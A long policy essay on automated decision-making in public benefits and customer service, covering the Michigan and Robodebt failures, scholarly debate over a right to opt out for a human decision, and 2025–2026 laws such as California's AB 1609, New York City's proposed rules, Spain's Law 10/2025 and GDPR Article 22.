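### Help that comes too late

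By April 2015, more than 26,000 unemployment cases in Michigan were waiting for a judge, according to Fox 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Meanwhile, people lost homes and cars, and some went bankrupt. Carr writes that some claimants still fail credit checks as a result. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017. The next month, the state announced refunds of $20.8 million. A court approved a further $20 million in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. That money went to about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had wrongly accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some of the others were ineligible because of when the state had first taken their money.

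Australia took almost as long. Lawyers started a class action in November 2019, and a 2021 settlement paid out about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then found new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so they will get around A$3,500 each on average after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone the scheme had pursued, because many documented deaths were connected to these debts. The judge, Jonathan Beach, said that no amount of money could ever be adequate.

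More staff would have shortened these waits, but a cheaper measure was available. The Royal Commission recommended that, as far as the law allows, staff not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. This doesn't require many experts, though it delays repayment by people who do owe money and gives them a reason to dispute the debt. It would have protected Australians who were still arguing with Centrelink, but not people in Michigan who learned of the accusation when their tax refund didn't arrive.

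## Should people be able to opt out of an automated process?

Pausing a disputed debt helps only someone who knows about the debt. An opt-out would work earlier, by letting people choose a human before the software has decided anything. Legal scholars disagree about whether people should have that choice. The case for it has five premises:

1. Every automated system fails on some cases.
2. The affected person often knows something about the case that the system lacks.
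3. Some people cannot use the system at all.
4. Anyone facing a weighty decision should get a hearing from someone who can answer for it.
5. Unless people can leave, the organisation running the system has little reason to fix its failures.

All five are plausible, but some of the underlying problems need only a good appeals process, or better testing before the system goes live, rather than an opt-out.

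### From the premises to a remedy

Cen and Raghavan explain in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) that some failures are inevitable when software bases its decisions on past data. If anyone could identify the exceptions in advance, they would correct the rule for those people. One common cause is missing information. In their example, a computer science department admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades, so it rejects people who studied something else but have relevant work experience. An applicant who doesn't know which facts the rule leaves out has no particular reason to opt out beforehand, but she has a good reason to appeal if she is rejected.

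Opting out can also lead to more wrong decisions, because humans make mistakes too. Suppose a benefits office's software gets 5% of decisions wrong and its staff get 10% wrong. If all 1,000 claimants use the software, 50 get a wrong decision. If a random 100 of them opt out, the staff make 10 mistakes where the software would have made 5, and the total rises to 55. But if those 100 have unusual cases, on which the software would have made 30 mistakes and the staff still make only 10, the total falls to 30. Whether an opt-out reduces errors depends on who uses it, and so largely on how well people understand their own cases.

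In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor could hardly have opted out, since she had no way of knowing in advance what the check would turn up, so she needed an appeal. The mother in Belfast, by contrast, knows that she drove home from Dublin, and would have known to ask for a human if HMRC had told her it was about to check travel records. Private knowledge therefore supports an opt-out only when the service explains beforehand what it will check.

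It doesn't always support a human, either. Cen and Raghavan wrote about rules with fixed inputs, which can't take in a fact that nobody planned for. A current language model can ask an open question and use the answer. But a chatbot that accepts the Belfast mother's explanation doesn't help her unless it can also check what she says and restart the payments.

People who cannot use the automated system have the most direct claim to an opt-out. An appeal doesn't help someone who never received a decision, such as the Colorado claimants without a suitable smartphone. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* bases its case for an exit partly on this kind of inequality, because "not everyone can afford to bear its distributive failures". Another automated option might be enough for some of them, such as a phone line for people without a smartphone, but others need a person. Requiring them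 to prove that need would make people who have just failed one test pass another. It is simpler to let anyone opt out without giving a reason, even though this argument applies only to a minority.

The premise about a hearing supports human involvement, but it does little to show that people should have a choice. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled out mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character, record and circumstances. Courts had to do this whether or not the defendant asked. For less drastic decisions, an appeal to someone with the power to change the result may be enough of a hearing.

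Each person who opts out takes up staff time, so a rising number of opt-outs gives managers a reason to find out what is wrong with the software. It also gives them a reason to hide the opt-out, which is cheaper than fixing the software. Public reports of the kind the Blueprint recommends would make that harder. Appeals also cost money, but Australia's benefits department kept averaging incomes despite repeatedly losing them. Huq would rely on regular audits instead, because he thinks individuals are too erratic a safeguard. Auditors can see patterns that no single claimant can, but they need access to the system, while a dissatisfied customer can act without waiting for an audit.

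### Huq's case against a right to a human

Huq finds Taylor's story troubling but misleading, because it draws attention to one wrong decision and away from all the others that a system produces. He considers four grounds for a right to a human decision and finds each inadequate: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the effects on society at large.

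He argues that machines usually make fewer mistakes than humans in jobs that either could do. He cites a study of domestic violence hearings which estimated that machine-led decisions could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Adding a human to correct the machine doesn't reliably help. In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, as binding on judges. Differences between judges then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

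Huq then considers a narrower right, open only to people the software has turned down. Catherine Taylor would use it, but so would people the software had rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. He expects the decision to appeal to depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on the merits of the case, and staff have no easy way to tell the two groups apart. An undeserving claimant who wins takes a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. This objection applies more strongly to opt-outs than to appeals, because opt-outs also send staff the cases that the software would have approved correctly.

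He also doesn't assume that an official treats people with more respect than a machine does. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and the official may dislike her. If software leaves out something important, he would rather the agency repaired it for everyone, since correcting individual cases could delay the repair. He thinks Taylor deserved "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means one that doesn't depend on flawed training data and meets normal industry standards. He calls the idea tentative and leaves much of the detail, including how to protect privacy and equality, to later work.

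The evidence on overrides is a good reason not to let officials adjust a risk score on a hunch, but a weaker reason not to let people correct a record. A probation officer is guessing what someone will do next year, whereas the Belfast mother would be supplying a fact about last summer that an official could check. Huq is right that many benefit rules fix in advance which facts count, so an applicant's extra reasons may be irrelevant, but the office can still have the relevant facts wrong. He compares Taylor to a defendant in a criminal trial, where the law accepts that courts will convict some innocent people, but a convicted defendant can appeal.

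A right to a better system also takes time to bring about improvements. Michigan ran its fraud software for almost two years before the agency switched off the automatic decisions. A repair in the twenty-second month would not have helped claimants accused in the first.

One of Huq's concessions also applies to Michigan. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past sees that the screen is blue, while the owner, who is out, can only work out that it probably is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what the screen was showing. Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past. If it punishes people based on general statistics, they have no reason to behave better, because their own conduct made no difference to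 the result. He thinks this exception is small because governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions. But a finding of fraud is about the past, and Michigan's software recorded one when a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire.

### A right to the machine

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's argument. He thinks a system should be judged by whether it has passed careful tests and repeated audits, not by whether a person runs it. Many people already prefer to deal with software. He gives the example of eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that many people who wait years for a human to rule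 on their claims against a government agency would take a fast automated ruling instead. He predicts that the public may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

This is a good argument against making everyone deal with a human, but it gives little reason to deny people the choice, since a customer who likes eBay's tool can keep using it while another asks for a person.

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention altogether. She objects that lawmakers judge machines against perfection instead of against the people who do the job now. She would compare the two on performance, reach, how easily their decisions can be explained, how easily their failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and who is liable. Her best example is aviation.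 In some airspace, aircraft may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, because the autopilot holds its height more precisely than pilots can.

An opt-out in that airspace would be absurd, largely because it would endanger people in other aircraft. Someone who insists that a human assess her pension endangers nobody. Lobel's duty to offer a good machine is compatible with an opt-out, and might be worth more than one to someone stuck with an overworked office. The two conflict only when the law forbids the human alternative, and showing that the machine is better on average isn't enough to justify that.

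### When the machine is much more accurate

Medical diagnosis is a difficult example for supporters of an opt-out. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents challenge one another's conclusions. Starting from a patient's first complaint, it asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results come in. Generalist doctors were given the same simulated cases. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Doctors were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 more ordinary cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Its tests also cost between a third and a half as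 much as the doctors' tests, by the estimates in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

The lead is probably not specific to Microsoft's design. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, reached 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Most of the advantage came from the underlying model, and newer models are already available.

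If a patient in an emergency department like the one in the study asks for a human instead of the software, her chance of a correct diagnosis drops from 80% to 47%, if the study's figures apply to her. She would benefit from opting out only if she knew something about her case that made the software more likely than not to be wrong, and she could probably give the software that information.

The study doesn't establish that choosing a doctor would reduce accuracy quite so much. The *Journal* cases are the kind that doctors normally pass to specialists, and the comparison included no specialists. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that the system questioned another AI agent instead of patients, and that this agent looked up the answers in existing records. The test therefore left out anything a patient might have mentioned in person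 but nobody had written down, and the case for a human relies on this sort of knowledge. Still, such corrections could shrink the 33-point gap a good deal without closing it, and the doctors had to work from the same records.

Lobel mentions experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse health care to have a human decide. She calls this irrational, and worries that laws requiring a human in high-stakes decisions encourage people to think that way. Patients who believe that the doctor is more accurate are mistaken, and the hospital should give them the figures. But a patient who knows the figures may still want a doctor, perhaps to explain the diagnosis to her family or to answer for it if it is wrong. An adult can already refuse a treatment that would probably save her life, so it would be strange to forbid her to see a less accurate doctor. A parent has a much weaker claim to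 choose the less accurate doctor for a sick child.

Opting out usually does little to get this patient a better diagnosis. It gives her control over who treats her, but she can have most of that control without losing the software's help. A doctor could see her, read the software's suggestions and take responsibility for the decision. Microsoft's planned trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comes close to this. Patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The danger is that the doctor overrules the software when it is right, as Huq's probation officers did.

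### Decisions without a right answer

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi respond to what they call the Awful Human Argument, the claim that people decide so badly that machines are bound to do better. They accept that people often decide badly, but point out that accuracy isn't the only aim of a decision about a person, and that sometimes nobody can say what an accurate decision would be. Diagnosis is an easier case for defenders of automation because the patient either has the disease or doesn't.

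Solove and Matsumi's main example is criminal justice. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but the proper length of the sentence depends on what punishment is for. Software may predict whether someone will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that prediction should count against compassion or fairness to the victim. The prediction itself is hard to check, because the sentence changes the future that the software predicted. A prisoner who gets training and finds work on release may avoid reoffending for that reason. Solove and Matsumi also see some value in human inconsistency. If one biased official turns someone down, another may not, but biased software turns down the same kind of person every time.

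AI progress has weakened part of their argument, the claim that algorithms could not make moral or value judgements. Most of their examples concern scoring tools, but current language models can discuss mitigating circumstances at length and often sensibly. Their stronger point is that such decisions involve a choice between values. Even if a model argued very well for a shorter sentence, people could still reasonably want the choice to be made by a judge whom they can hold to account.

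Most service decisions mix questions of fact, such as whether a claimant lived in the UK last August, with questions of judgment, such as whether to waive her debt because repaying it would mean losing her home. Claimants have a much better reason to want a human for the questions of judgment.

Solove and Matsumi are also skeptical of having people oversee automated decisions. In one study they cite, warning participants about the limits of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had no significant effect on their decisions. Their argument therefore supports having humans make some decisions from the start, which goes further than an opt-out but gives the affected person no say.

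Cen and Raghavan also place the duty on the decision-maker. They argue that everyone has a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Before using such a rule to harm someone, the organisation must take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception. How much care it must take depends on the harm the decision could do, how much the rule takes account of the person's circumstances (individualisation), and uncertainty, which may come from missing information or from things nobody can know yet. They imagine an official deciding at birth whether to lock someone up for life as a future murderer. Even if the official had every fact available that day, the future would be too uncertain to justify it.

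A human can often reduce uncertainty that comes from missing information by asking a question or looking at a document. But if the uncertainty is about what will happen in the future, a human can't reduce it any better than the software can, so sending the case to a person achieves little. Cen and Raghavan suggest choosing the less harmful option in that situation.

This right doesn't let people cancel a decision they dislike merely by claiming to be an exception. An organisation that takes enough care respects the right even if its decision turns out to be wrong. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it, even though some of the sentences would turn out to be suitable. In the Belfast case, HMRC would have had to ask, before it stopped any money, whether travel data could show that someone had left for good when the UK has an open land border with Ireland. It would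 have owed her that whether or not she phoned, whereas an opt-out leaves her to spot the problem herself.

### A right to a human or a right to choose one

*The right to human decision* separates three rights that are often discussed as one: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. Governments of most of the world's population have endorsed some version of these rights. Laws have tended to favour the right to contest. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 19 laws and bills that restrict fully automated decisions and found that 12 let people ask a human to reconsider afterwards. Europe's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, with exceptions.

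Under a right to a human, a human takes part in the decision whether or not the claimant wants one. A Nevada claimant gets a referee even if she would rather accept the software's draft and have her money sooner. Under a right to choose, she could take the draft. This is kinder to people in a hurry, and it addresses Coglianese's point that many people prefer machines. But it works only if the choice is fair. If the human route takes six months and the automated one takes six minutes, someone with rent to pay will choose the software even if she doesn't trust it.

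Opting out changes very little for a claimant if the human who takes her case relies on the same software. An official who never sees the software's score can't simply defer to it, but a doctor who never sees the software's diagnosis loses the benefit of it. The best arrangement probably depends on how good the software is. The service should tell patients and claimants what its staff rely on when someone opts out, including any score or draft the software has already produced.

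### Other people's time

People who opt out use staff time that others are waiting for. How much longer the others wait depends on how busy the staff already are, but even a short delay raises a question of fairness, because a confident customer who dislikes chatbots may be served before someone who can't use one. Huq's prediction about appeals applies here too, since the people who know they can opt out, and who persist, are unlikely to be the ones who most need to.

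It seems better to let anyone opt out of an automated process, and handle the cases in order of urgency, than to allow opt-outs only for people with a good reason. Requiring a reason would mean staff had to question everyone who asked, which takes time and puts off the least confident. Under the urgency rule, a family whose benefits have stopped would go ahead of a customer with a question about a tariff, whatever reason each had for wanting a person. The customer might wait longer than in a first-come, first-served queue, but could still use the chatbot.

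The people who use the software also owe something to those it fails. Everyone else gets a faster service because the organisation has accepted a rule that is wrong for a few people, and without a fallback those few are left with the wrong result. Cen and Raghavan object to decision-makers who use good average results to justify treating the exceptions badly. Some of the money that automation saves could pay for staff to deal with those cases. If an operator cuts those staff and opt-outs then hold up the queue, the operator has caused much of the problem. But under the procedure Cen and Raghavan suggest for challenging a decision, the organisation could defend itself by showing that doing better would have required significant resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The claimant could then reply with a practical alternative.

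Opting out sometimes puts other people in danger, rather than just making them wait longer. If a defendant opted out of a more accurate risk assessment before a bail hearing, the less accurate one would also affect his neighbours. He has a strong claim to a hearing, but no good claim to choose a method that protects them less well. An emergency patient who opts out bears most of the risk herself. Diagnosis is therefore one of the easier cases in which to allow an opt-out, even though opting out there does the least for a person's prospects.

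### Where appropriate

The Blueprint's "where appropriate" would be more definite if it depended on the stakes of the service, how easily a mistake can be undone, and whether the person could have gone elsewhere.

When the stakes are low, as with a film recommendation, people can ignore the result. High stakes make both a hearing and accuracy more important, which is why Lobel and the Blueprint draw such different conclusions from them. An organisation should therefore need more evidence to refuse an opt-out when the stakes are high. If it can show that its software does better than its staff, including for people in unusual circumstances, it has a reasonable case for offering an appeal but no opt-out. If it hasn't checked, it has no basis for telling people that they would be worse off with a human.

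An appeal is usually enough when a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a library fine that can be refunded. Stopped benefits are harder to put right, because back payments don't undo an eviction. An opt-out would help claimants who saw the problem coming. Continuing payments until a human had reviewed the case would help more people, because claimants wouldn't need to know their rights, though the state would lose some money to people who were not entitled to it. When a decision can't be postponed or reversed, as with an urgent operation, an appeal comes too late, so the person has to be able to ask for a human beforehand.

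Someone who dislikes an online shop's chatbot can buy from another shop, so the law has less reason to interfere. A Child Benefit claimant can't take her claim to a rival of HMRC, so she has no way out of the automated process unless HMRC provides one. Her claim to an opt-out is among the strongest, though fraud complicates it. Job applicants can choose among many employers, but that choice is worth very little if most of them use the same hiring algorithm. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a popular algorithm that underrates one particular applicant. If a human recruiter underrated him, the next might not, but every employer using the algorithm could reject him for the same reason. If most employers use it, he has nearly as good a claim to a human as the Child Benefit claimant.

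## What does the law require?

The Blueprint's "where appropriate" standard was never law, and no major jurisdiction gives people a general right to deal with a human. Existing laws impose two separate duties. One requires companies to let customers reach a person, whatever their problem. The other requires organisations to let people refuse an automated decision or contest it before a human.

Some laws help customers reach a person, and others govern automated decisions. A customer stuck with a chatbot that keeps repeating itself needs the first kind. A man whose loan application was rejected by the bank's software can probably reach the bank, but he needs it to have a duty to reconsider. Laws on reaching a person are recent and apply mostly to companies, while laws on automated decisions are older and, in Europe, also bind public bodies.

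### California's 15 minutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the US, and protects customers whose account address is in California. During a company's regular business hours, each of its customer service channels must offer a simple way to ask for a person, such as a spoken request, a typed command or a menu option. A chatbot may still answer first, but the company can't pass it off as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if customers are likely to be misled.

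Once a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to an agent within 15 minutes or to schedule a call from an agent at a specific time within one business day. After an agent has answered, the company must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds and transfer queues to an hour.

The company appears to be free to choose between connecting a caller within 15 minutes and offering an appointment. A business that offered every caller an appointment for the next day would seem to comply without connecting anyone within 15 minutes, and someone who asked on a Friday afternoon might wait until Monday. An earlier draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in April, would have required the company to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between an appointment and a connection as soon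 as feasible, and between text, email and phone. The final act contains none of these requirements.

The act also defines "good faith" generously. A company satisfies it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance, so one that staffs its phones sensibly but occasionally misses the limit hasn't broken the law. Emergencies, outages and other events beyond a company's control also excuse it. The act doesn't require companies to publish or record their waiting times, so prosecutors will have to rely on complaints and whatever data a company happens to hold.

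Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the act doesn't specify whether each failed request is a separate violation. If a company failed 1,000 customers and each counted separately, it could owe almost $10 million. If a court treated all the failures as one initial violation, it would owe at most $5,000. Customers can't sue under the act, but according to an article in the National Law Review, they may still use a breach as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

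The act's exemptions are broad. Hospitals are exempt for nearly all their communications, including billing and appointments, and so are credit reporting agencies. Telephone and water companies are exempt where they comply with the state regulator's own service rules. The act excludes services with a free version, so it doesn't help someone locked out of a free social media account. It also doesn't cover public agencies, though the worst failures in Michigan, Colorado and Australia all happened in public benefits.

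AB 1609 also does not require the person who answers to have any authority. It defines an "agent" as any natural person who provides customer service or technical support for the company, so someone who can only read a decision back to the caller qualifies.

### How five minutes became fifteen

The first version of the bill was much stricter. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), the bill author's announcement of 20 January, said the bill would guarantee a live representative within five minutes of a request, by phone or online chat. The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill, arguing that chatbots leave customers stuck and threaten its members' jobs.

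By 19 March the bill would also have stopped companies from keeping a caller on hold for more than five minutes at a time, or ten in total, and it seemed to require every covered business to offer a phone line. Within a week the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, accepted in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that customers can struggle to reach a human, but called the response times too rigid.

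The main opposition came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which wrote for a coalition of insurers, technology companies, debt collectors and other businesses. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of 9 April, argued that a fixed deadline would make agents hurry each call to reach the next person in the queue. It said customers with complicated problems would get worse answers, because agents couldn't keep them on hold while looking something up. Its best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move the pension. The company has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and an agent who rushes these checks may hand the money to a thief.

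Five days later, Zbur amended the bill. The five-minute limit became 15 minutes, the ten-minute cap on total hold time became an hour, and companies would only have to make a "good faith effort" to meet them. The timing suggests the opposition had some effect, but the record doesn't show which argument was persuasive.

The Chamber's objection was strongest against the ten-minute cap on holds. Agents often put callers on hold to do something useful, such as asking a supervisor, and the cap would have discouraged that. The objection is weaker against a limit on the wait for an agent, because a company can meet that limit by hiring more people or calling customers back. A company that did neither would still be under pressure to shorten calls, more so if the limit required many extra staff. The letter gives no data on whether agents cut calls short under existing targets.

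CalChamber was still opposed in June. In another letter, it asked for longer deadlines (48 hours for deferred contact), lower fines, and a chance to correct a first violation before paying anything. It also wanted customers to have a right to a human only after the chatbot had failed to help them, which would have let companies decide how long customers had to keep trying. Lawmakers didn't adopt that condition, so customers covered by the act can ask for a person straight away.

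In the same letter, the Chamber asked whether a company meets the 15-minute limit by connecting a caller to any live representative, or only to one who can deal with the problem, such as a fraud specialist. The final act leaves the question to its definition of an agent, which doesn't require any particular skill or authority. The act also limits the total time in holds and transfer queues to one hour, which gives customers some protection against being passed from one person to another.

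In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), InternetWorks, a group of online businesses, predicted that companies would abandon helpful chatbots if offering one to even a few users required them to provide human support to everyone. That was a reasonable criticism of the April bill, which covered only companies that offered a chatbot. The final act applies to large businesses whether or not they use one, so a company can't avoid this duty by dropping its chatbot. InternetWorks also complained that free services would be covered, although the version before the committee excluded them.

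The Assembly passed the bill by 56 votes to 16 and accepted the Senate's changes by 58 to 18 on 31 August. Software suppliers were already adapting. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the customer service software company Zendesk no longer charges for AI conversations that a human finishes, which removes one small reason for its clients to resent a hand-off.

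### Food delivery and New York City

California had already applied a looser rule to a single industry. The California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025), which Newsom signed that October, requires delivery apps to provide a clear way to contact a natural person. An app may use an automated system first, but the company must promptly connect the customer to a person if the system can't address her concern. The act doesn't set a time limit in minutes or specify who decides that the system has failed. For a cold or missing dinner, this probably matters less than the act's other main provision, a full refund for an order that is wrong or never arrives. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)*, Uber supported the bill and the trade group TechNet opposed it.

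On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a further-reaching rule on automated customer service, covering phone menus as well as AI. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city, without California's revenue threshold. However, Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) notes that the rule would not cover businesses under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks.

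Unlike California, which limits how long a customer waits, New York would limit how much she has to do to reach a person. A company would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system and let them transfer to a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without giving a reason. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it would have to explain another way to get human help, such as leaving a message and receiving a reply by a stated time. PayPal's assistant would not meet these requirements, because it offered a customer a human four times without providing one.

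Under the proposal, a company that advertises customer service would also break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to irrelevant menus or gave them wrong information. Steven Fulop, who runs the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. An inspector could answer much of that question by checking whether customers came back with the same complaint. Companies would have to keep records of the interactions for at least three years, which would give the city evidence that California's prosecutors may lack.

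Under New York City's proposed rules, a company that used an automated system without a proper route to a human would be presumed to be deceiving customers unless it proved otherwise. Fines would start at $525, rise to $1,050 for a second violation and reach $3,500 for later ones. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* adds that another city proposal, which would let consumers sue, could make violations much more expensive.

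In the same article, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether reaching a human will solve anything if the human has to follow a script or has no authority. He also expects the cost of compliance to raise prices. His doubt about human help applies to California's act as well, since neither law sets out what the human must be able to do.

The rule was still a proposal in late November, when Legal 500's *Don’t Try This In New York City* listed it among upcoming risks for companies. Early reports put the public hearing on 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gave 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline, possibly because the city had extended the consultation. The city has not set a date for the rule to take effect.

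Most other American laws require only disclosure. Maine and Utah, for example, make companies tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. In 2025 two US senators proposed letting customers insist on a transfer to a call centre in the United States, but Congress hasn't passed the proposal.

### Reaching a person in Europe

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, sets a faster target than California's. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telephone. These companies can't make an automated system the only way to get help, and they must meet 95% of callers' requests for a person within about three minutes. The law dates from December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so most must comply fully from the end of December 2026.

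EU Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers in all member states a narrower right, which covers financial services bought at a distance, such as loans and insurance policies sold online. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. The directive is meant to ensure that customers understand what they are buying, so the person has to explain the contract but doesn't have to reconsider a refusal.

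The European Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, a wider consumer law on manipulative design and other online practices. It has scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, which usually takes more than a year, so for now the act gives customers no right to reach a person.

### Decisions made by software

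The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example.

Under three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore works like an opt-out in principle, but for many commercial decisions it lets people appeal instead.

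In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, claiming that the details were a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Under that reading, the bureau would have escaped Article 22 because it didn't grant loans, and the bank couldn't have explained a score that it hadn't calculated.

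This reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If Dutch caseworkers nearly always followed Avola's welfare advice, an applicant who was refused could argue that the software's advice was the real decision. The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", so the applicant would need evidence of how often officials departed from the advice.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which organisations may take fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. These changes would make automation easier to justify but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The Parliament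 and the member states would still have to approve them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Most organisations can now take significant decisions by software alone without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and, on request, provide human intervention and a way to contest it. The act treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement".

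The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or assess claims for public benefits, to design them so that a human can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The overseers must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But these duties don't give the public any right to speak to the overseers.

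The duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The companies that make these systems needed technical standards that weren't ready. The act's simpler requirement to tell people they are talking to a chatbot kept its original date.

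### Automated decisions in the United States

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027, the same day AB 1609 takes effect. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker.

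These rules are unusual because they define what the human has to do. A decision is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

If the rules do apply, the business must explain the technology in advance and let people opt out of it. But it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the result. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because only people who dislike their result will use it, whereas anyone can opt out. The rules also contain exceptions for some decisions about hiring and allocating work, if the technology works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

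As introduced, SB 947, a 2026 California bill, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to investigate the case independently. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar but broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The case for involving a human before the decision is unusually strong for dismissals, because an appeal may take weeks while the worker has no wages.

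Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have let people appeal an unfavourable decision on matters such as a job or a loan, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and still provides for human review. As with California's appeal, the review comes only after the automated decision.

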